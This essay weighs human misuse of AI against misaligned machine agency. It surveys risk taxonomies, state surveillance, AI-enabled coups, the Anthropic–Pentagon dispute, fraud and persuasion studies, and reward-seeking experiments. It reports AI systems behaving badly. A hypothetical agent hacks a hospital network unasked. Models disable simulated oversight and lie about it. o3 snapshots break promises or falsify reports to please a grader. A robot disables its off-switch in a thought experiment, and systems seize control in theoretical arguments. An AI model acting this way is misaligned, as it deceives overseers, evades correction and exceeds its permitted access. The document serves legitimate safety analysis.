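# Human Misuse of AI and Machine Agency: Which Source of Harm Should Come First

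## Human misuse, machine agency and the harms that fit neither

Artificial intelligence can do harm because people use it to cause harm, or because a system pursues objectives that nobody meant it to have. Researchers disagree about which danger is larger and which should get attention first. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that either could cause a catastrophe once AI agents become generally intelligent. They also argue that there is a tradeoff between reducing the two risks, because many current methods for making a system follow its makers' goals plausibly also make it more useful to people with harmful goals.

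*Human misuse* is harm that occurs when a person or institution directs an AI system towards a harmful end and the system does roughly what they tell it. This can include lawful use by a state. *Machine agency* is a system's capacity to choose actions that advance an objective over many steps. This definition does not require feeling or awareness.

Human misuse and machine agency can occur together. If a hacker's AI agent plans and carries out a week-long break-in almost unsupervised, it exercises considerable agency, but the case is still misuse because the agent is carrying out the hacker's instructions. Those who put machine agency first fear agency combined with *misalignment*, a mismatch between the objectives a system acts on and those its developers or users intended.

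*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term more narrowly, for scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Misalignment is only one possible cause. Somebody could also build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less of it.

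*Structural harm* arises from many separate decisions and incentives, with no malicious user and no misaligned system needed.

### Sorting a case

Most cases can be sorted by asking whose objective the harmful act served and whether the harm would have occurred if the system had followed its instructions.

Suppose a criminal gang orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom, leaving them unavailable for two days. This is human misuse, because the agent causes the harm by following instructions that serve the gang's objective. Making the agent more obedient would therefore make the harm worse.

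An AI agent can also break into a network without being told to. Suppose a health analyst asks an agent to compile waiting times at forty hospitals from published sources. One hospital doesn't publish its figures, so the agent exploits a flaw in the hospital's login page and crashes the records server while copying the data. Getting into the network was an *instrumental goal*, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and no person had that goal. This is misaligned machine agency, and more obedience would have helped, because the server would have stayed up if the agent had kept to published sources.

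Harm can also come from a mistake. Suppose a security company uses an AI tool to scan a client's computers, and the tool misreads the range of addresses it was given. It floods a hospital's server outside that range with test traffic until the server fails. The failure serves no one's objective, including the tool's, and it would not have happened if the tool had scanned the right addresses.

Finally, suppose the hospital is in a market where a dozen firms are racing to sell AI assistants. Buyers reward whoever ships first, so every firm skimps on security testing and gives its assistant broad access to records. The assistants do what their users ask, but sooner or later an intruder gets in through one of them. This harm is structural because no firm wanted it, and one careful firm would mostly lose its customers to the others and leave hospitals about as exposed as before.

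The market is also a different kind of answer from the other three. It explains why a system was vulnerable, while the others identify the intruder, which may be the gang, the analyst's agent or the misdirected scanner. So a full account of a single incident may need both a structural cause and one of the others.

### How the main classifications divide the field

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) appeared when most discussion of AI risk recognised only misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories fix attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective and gave a way to tell when it applies. Changing one malicious person's motives or access would substantially reduce a misuse risk, and a more careful engineer would do the same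 for an accident risk. A structural risk stays about the same even after one agent behaves differently.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 illustrates how competitive and organizational pressure can contribute to a harm that looks like a plain accident. Commentators initially blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

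Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed a new classification. It sorts risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary, so that each group shares a set of remedies. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, and the system does not know it will cause harm. For example, an agent might overload a power line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented them.

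This splits the 2019 scheme's "accident" category by whether the system causes harm "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use that word broadly, to cover an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training and even a model that training has taught to regard some harmful action as good. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes. For a system that may be working around its overseers, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on access. They leave both mistakes and structural risks out of the paper's scope, because they judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely and think structural risks require new norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. Their scheme therefore reflects a developer's perspective and is most detailed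 for the risks that a developer has tools to address.

Bengio and colleagues, writing for governments, use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions take in both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report's two examples are labour markets and human autonomy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, the large-scale harm that a general-purpose model might do.)

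Here is where the hospital cases would land.

| Hospital case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gang orders the break-in | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Analyst's agent breaks in unasked | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| Scanner hits the wrong network | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Rushed market leaves the door open | Structure | Structural risk | No clear home; systemic risk is nearest |

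All three schemes can easily classify the gang's break-in. The dispute is about cases like the analyst's agent, which two of the schemes put in the same category as a scanner that misread an address. A figure for "accidents" or "malfunctions" is therefore a very poor measure of how much harm comes from misaligned agency. The rushed market fits the 2026 scheme badly because Bengio and colleagues treat the pressure to put speed before safety mainly as an obstacle to managing risk.

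*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists organisational failure and competitive deployment as pathways separate from misalignment and harmful human use, which would give the Uber engineers' decision its own category. These categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which is both misuse and misalignment.

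### What the MIT repository counts

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that combines many existing frameworks of AI risk. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024, latest text March 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The database reached its fourth version in December 2025, adding nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

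Coders give each risk an entity (human, AI or other), an intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and a timing (before or after deployment). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's home page, defines "intentional" as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be an AI system's. Coders would label the gang's break-in human and intentional, the analyst's agent AI and intentional, and the scanner AI and unintentional.

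Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail to code, 42% were attributed to AI, 38% to humans (37% in one passage of the paper) and 21% were coded as "other", which covers risks that arise between people and systems as well as unclear descriptions. 35% of the risks were coded as intentional, 35% as unintentional and the rest as unspecified.

The 42% for AI and 38% for humans count entries in frameworks, so they can't show a near tie between machine agency and human misuse. A danger that many authors list gets many entries, and Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity. (In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks from the same taxonomy.) The categories are also broader than misuse and machine agency. "Human" includes a company's careless decision to release a system,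 and "AI" includes errors such as a scanner misreading an address. From the two sets of percentages alone, the share of entries that are both human and intentional could be anywhere from zero to 35%.

The coding is also less reliable than the percentages suggest. A single reviewer coded each risk based on how its source presented it, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes. Still, the repository does show that people who write AI risk frameworks don't, as a group, treat the subject as mainly about either human misuse or machine agency.

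### Where the sorting breaks down

Suppose an interior ministry, acting under a valid statute, uses an AI system to track citizens' movements and flag those who attend protests. By the two sorting questions, this is clearly human misuse, because the surveillance serves the ministry's objective and the system follows its instructions.

Other schemes classify this kind of surveillance less clearly. In Shah and colleagues' definition, misuse goes against the developer's intent, which excludes a ministry that builds its own surveillance system or buys one sold for that purpose. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of their paper, puts surveillance that challenges democratic processes under structural risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists "malicious surveillance" under malicious actors, so applying its category means deciding whether a ministry acting under a statute is malicious. Bengio and colleagues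 define misuse as deliberate use to cause harm, but the officials would say they are preventing harm.

The disagreement is about whose standard makes a use harmful, and technical facts about the system will not settle it. Anyone who estimates the size of the misuse problem by the developer's standard will leave out much of what states do.

Vague orders cause a different difficulty. Suppose the analyst had instead told the agent to "get me figures for all forty hospitals by Friday, whatever it takes". By breaking in, the agent would have followed the letter of its instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests with the same ambiguity, in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when challenged, made false statements about what they had done. The wording of the order supports reading this either as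 a sign of misalignment or as obedience to a reckless order.

Part of the trouble is that misalignment is always relative to somebody. Bengio and colleagues measure it against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. An agent can be aligned with a hurried analyst but misaligned with the developer who trained it to stay out of other people's networks. By the same reasoning, even the gang's agent is misaligned if its developer trained it to refuse such orders. Asking who the adversary is, as Shah and colleagues do, settles the gang's case but not the analyst's, because the analyst is careless rather than hostile.

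In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the post to mean that much of the risk of catastrophe might come from negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" already carries blame when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" suggests instead that no specific person or organisation was at fault. On that view, a negligent release is a kind of accident and needs no new category. When an order is vague, a workable rule is to ask what the person giving it would have said if the agent had described its plan first. The harm counts as misalignment if that person would have been appalled, and as misuse if they would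 not have minded.

The two questions cannot separate mass job loss from misuse. They produce the same answers as in the case of the criminal gang, because the software follows its instructions and serves an employer's objective while people lose their livelihoods. Yet hardly anyone would call a firm that automates its invoicing a misuser. The firm isn't aiming at the harm, and its restraint alone would save few jobs across the economy. This fits the structural pattern, under which Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed labour displacement in 2019. Sorting harms therefore also requires their question of whether a change in one person's or one system's behaviour would have removed most of the risk. The answer depends on the market. If a single company supplied most of the automation, its choices could matter a great deal, and the structural label would fit less well.

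## How people use AI for surveillance and coercion

An interior ministry that wants to flag protesters has to collect data, identify the people in it, predict which of them will resist, and act on the prediction. AI makes the first three steps much cheaper. Acting still depends heavily on people, who can refuse, and much of the worry about AI and tyranny is about how long that dependence will last.

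### From the camera to the arrest

Labour used to be the main limit on surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. Somebody also had to review what they gathered, and a secret police force can easily record more conversations than its staff have time to hear.

Most of the raw data for surveillance now comes from phones, cameras, bank cards and social media rather than informants. At this stage, AI mainly helps agencies process the data. It can transcribe calls, translate messages, describe video and link records that agencies hold in separate databases. In a court brief, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) described how broadly the US Defense Department and other agencies already collect data, and warned of the dangers of applying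 AI tools to it. People still have to install the cameras, and phone companies or data brokers have to hand over their records, willingly or under a legal order.

A facial-recognition system can compare a face in a crowd with millions of identity photographs in seconds, which no team of officers could do. Any state that issues identity cards already has the photographs. The number of mistakes grows with the crowd. Suppose 100,000 people cross a square, including 20 wanted organisers, and the system recognises 18 of the organisers but wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It will produce about 118 alerts, and about 100 of them will point to the wrong person. Officers have to check the alerts to avoid detaining those bystanders, but a government that mostly wants to frighten people away from squares may not mind detaining them.

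Predicting who will resist is harder, because so few people ever organise resistance that there are few past cases to learn from. Governments are interested anyway. In an October 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI described a user with apparent links to a Chinese government body who asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to detect travel by Uyghurs and others whom the police considered high-risk. The request doesn't establish that anyone built the system.

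At the last step, software can refuse someone a train ticket or freeze a bank account with almost no human help, but an arrest needs officers and a prison needs guards. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas and then revoke their visas. AI reduces the work of searching, but removing somebody from the country still takes agents. The US military says it also keeps people at the last step when it uses force. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, it used such tools in the war with Iran while humans made the final decisions.

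### Evidence that surveillance suppresses protest

The best-known study of whether AI surveillance works is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether local unrest in China leads officials to buy facial-recognition AI and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. It draws on 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

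After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and places that had bought more of it had less unrest later. Simply comparing places could mislead, because a government that buys cameras may also hire more police. The economists therefore also used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather outdoors but doesn't depend on what governments buy. Weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought the technology.

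Selling to the state also helped the firms innovate. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent while spending on it builds the country's capacity to innovate. Repression therefore does not necessarily hold back the industry that supplies it.

The study relies on contracts, which show that officials bought equipment but not how well or how much they used it. Its unrest data come from a database built on news reports in a country that censors its news, so some of the apparent calm could be missing coverage. The data also end in 2020, before any government had language models that could read a whole population's messages. The study is good evidence that easier identification can reduce protest in a state whose police are already willing to act on it. It doesn't show how much making prediction easier would add to that effect, or what would happen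 if the police were unwilling.

### Coups without willing soldiers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines that last possibility. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and both can refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

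If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a plotter would need far fewer willing people. As a made-up example, if a coup needs ten people to carry out its key orders, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If AI cuts the ten to three, the chance rises to 51%. Real refusals are not independent, because officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. But the plotter still benefits from each person AI replaces, well before it can replace a whole army.

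Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They see three ways in which such systems would make coups easier:

- A head of state or company leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that survives after the army or government adopts them.
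- A small group could get exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match.

The likeliest plotters, on this account, are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are not exempt.

One reply is that AI systems can refuse orders too. Developers could train military models to obey the law and reject orders to attack a parliament, as Davidson and his co-authors want, and such models might be more dependable than frightened conscripts. But the person with the most to gain may also control the training. That person could alter every copy of a model with a single change, instead of having to persuade or threaten a thousand soldiers separately. The safeguard therefore depends on outside checks on whoever can make that change.

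Another objection is that rivals will also have AI. If courts, opposition parties, other companies and other branches of the armed forces use systems of about the same strength, no small group has an overwhelming advantage, and exclusive access matters little. Secret loyalties would still be dangerous, because the rivals may all be using copies of the same compromised model. The likelihood of a coup therefore depends on how concentrated the best systems are, which nobody can determine from the technology alone.

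A further objection is that the plotter might not end up in charge. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If that is right, a human coup succeeds as planned only when the systems are well aligned with the plotter, and a failed one could turn into loss of control. (Whether rule by such a person would be worse than rule by machines is a separate argument.)

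No one has staged a coup of this kind, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on argument. The strongest part of that argument is the claim that people's ability to refuse orders is a check on power, which automation would weaken. The timing is much less certain, because soldiers do physical work and AI has so far advanced faster at office work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

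Davidson and his co-authors wrote about future systems, but in early 2026 a dispute broke out between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) over who may set limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

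US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

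In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. The one on surveillance was mainly about misuse by a government acting within the law, since Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It also argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The prohibition on weapons was mainly about error, because Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do.

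The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. According to Fox News, its spokesman also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have made little practical difference to it. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the department wanted to leave the judgement to the government. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) points out that Anthropic's proposed terms would keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. That person could also refuse an unlawful order, a check that Davidson and his co-authors worry about losing.

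On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

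Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first statute. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also said that the department was free to choose another vendor. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was already fast-tracking that move.

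In Washington, the federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September, under the other statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. This resembles the fear of hidden loyalties in the coup argument, but here the developer is the suspect. A company that cannot access a deployed model still trains the next version. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, so the two rulings differ on the evidence as well as the statute.

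On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent reported that month that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would put every defence contractor at risk. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

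Whichever side wins, the case is a poor model for controlling state misuse of AI, because the limits depended on one company's willingness to lose business. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### Extortion, fraud and sexual deepfakes

Threatening or deceiving people one at a time takes criminals hours of work, which AI can reduce. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Such a campaign would once have needed a team, but the agent helped the criminal break in and steal data, went through the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

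The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 includes more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or around 4% of all losses in the report. The true share could be much higher, because victims who never realise that a voice on the phone was synthetic won't mention AI. It could also be lower if some people blamed AI for ordinary scams.

Offenders use sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, to humiliate the people shown or to extort money and more images from them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a sample of 20,000 images made by the chatbot Grok and estimated from it that Grok produced about three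 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026.

None of these numbers measures how many people criminals have coerced with AI. Anthropic counts the cases it catches on its own service, the FBI counts complaints, and the other two count files. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. The figures show that misuse is already hurting many people, but not that it is hurting more people than some other kind of AI harm. They are also little guide to catastrophic misuse, which would probably look quite different.

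### Open and covert persuasion

People can also be influenced without threats. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI can do this. One found that AI outperforms the best human persuaders, and the other found that eight weeks of AI persuasion changed hardly anyone's mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The figure was 8.3 points for elite debaters (four of them world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Another experiment gave participants a £1 bonus that they could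 donate to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, so the advantage is at least as useful to a fraudster as to an honest charity.

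Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a company or government might try in secret. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly split them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

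| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The estimate of 1 point is also compatible with no effect at all, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The obvious explanation is that the covert arguments rarely reached users. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

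But low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never saw a mention, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the limits of covert persuasion. The chatbot could mention the policy only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and the average user had only two or three such sessions. It could not make dozens of claims and answer each objection, as the AI did to such effect in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues.

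Timing may also matter, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

So the two studies are compatible. AI is very persuasive when people are willing to argue with it at length, but a persuader who has to stay hidden rarely gets that chance. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations. This is convincing for a company that secretly biases a popular assistant, but less so for campaigns and fraudsters who start the conversation themselves, for instance by text message, and don't need to hide that they want something.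 A 1-point shift, if real, could also decide a close election.

A state that controls which chatbots people may use can also withhold information. According to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots accordingly decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Neither persuasion experiment tested this kind of control. A refusal takes effect when a user asks about the forbidden subject, so it doesn't depend on a natural opening in the conversation.

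## How AI systems cause harm by pursuing their own objectives

People worry about machine agency because an AI system could do serious damage that nobody wants if training left it with objectives that nobody chose. This differs from surveillance, fraud and covert persuasion, where somebody wants the result that the system helps to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system with such objectives need not be conscious or hostile. It only has to plan towards the wrong goal and have enough access to the world to act on its plans.

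### From reward to objective

In reinforcement learning, developers use a *grader*, usually automated, to score a model's attempts at a task, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, because nobody can write "be useful and honest" as a formula for a computer to optimise. For example, developers may want code that works, while the grader only checks whether the code passes a list of tests.

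A model can learn an objective that fits its training reward but not what its designers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. During training the two objectives produced the same behaviour, so the mistake became visible only when the researchers moved the coin.

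A language model can adopt the grader's approval as its objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model gave an even one.

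Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because when a grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an aligned one. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and OpenAI leaders who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped the two. They measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of what each copy's documents said the grader rewards.

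Researchers tested four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, starting with matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

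The next experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
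| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the change came mainly from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

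These snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker or unclear on two of the four main coding tests. But the method looks sound. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it mostly identified the right party. The main exception was the model trained to please users. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader far more than the original model did, with a gap of 86 points compared with 33.

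The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other objective. The difference is important for safety. The first kind of model has no clear goal once the grading stops, but the second would have a reason to behave well only as long as people could still correct it. The older, more theoretical worry begins with this second kind.

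### The argument from instrumental goals

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that very different objectives lead to many of the same instrumental goals. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan over long periods and outperform people at almost all intellectual work.
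2. Training will leave some of these systems with final objectives that the developers did not intend.
3. For most final objectives, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources, keeps running, keeps its objectives unchanged and is free from interference.
4. A system that plans well will recognise this and act on it, unless the costs outweigh the gains.
5. People control the resources and can interfere, so taking control away from them would serve most final objectives.
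6. Some of these systems will be able to take control at little cost.
7. So some system with unintended objectives will probably take control away from people.

The experiments with o3 support premise 2, at least for a model without safety training. Premise 3 is plausible for most objectives, though not all (a system whose only objective was to be switched off would be an exception). The disputes are mainly about premises 4 and 6. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stipulate that the system is capable enough to dominate humanity. They describe the argument as credible given current research but not yet established, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, but say this depends on the system and its constraints, and that each step towards catastrophe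 needs its own evidence.

### Drives, costs and habits

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people tend to confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have that urge because they are social animals, and evolution favoured ancestors who competed for status. AI systems have not gone through that selection, they argued, so they have no reason to share the urge.

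This is a good reply to science fiction, but the seven-step argument doesn't assume that machines have urges. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has debated LeCun on this point, uses the example of a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot can disable the switch without penalty, its chance of success rises from 99% to 100%, so the best plan includes disabling the switch even if the robot has no survival instinct.

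LeCun answers that developers would have to be foolish to give a powerful machine such a bare objective, and that they can add safeguards. The disagreement is then about whether training can reliably install those safeguards. The o3 results are discouraging because keeping a promise is the sort of safeguard developers would want to add, and the late snapshot mostly kept its promise only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. LeCun is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a wish for power, but he would need a further argument to show that training can't produce one.

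The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) accepts that machines may be strategic but questions whether seeking extreme power is a good strategy. Sharadin holds that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Anyone who argues that machines will seek extreme power must therefore show that it would serve their goals better than a moderate amount, and often it may not. A system whose goal is to prove a theorem would probably gain more from working on the theorem than from fighting governments and risking defeat.

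How strong a reason an AI system has to seize control depends on its objective. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system has a 90% chance of reaching its objective by ordinary means. Successfully seizing control would raise that to 99%, but a failed attempt would get the system shut down. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of failure is below about 9%. Now suppose the objective is to produce as much of something as possible, and controlling the world's resources would let the system produce a thousand times more. A system that maximises the expected amount should make the attempt even if it has a 99.8% chance of failing.

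Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely on this second kind of case. An objective such as "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight", and they think companies have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended objectives. They also argue that a far superior system would need little effort and few resources to disempower people. A system that can do many things at once might also seek power even if that is not the best means to its objective, just as people who know that water is their most urgent need for survival still look after their health in other ways.

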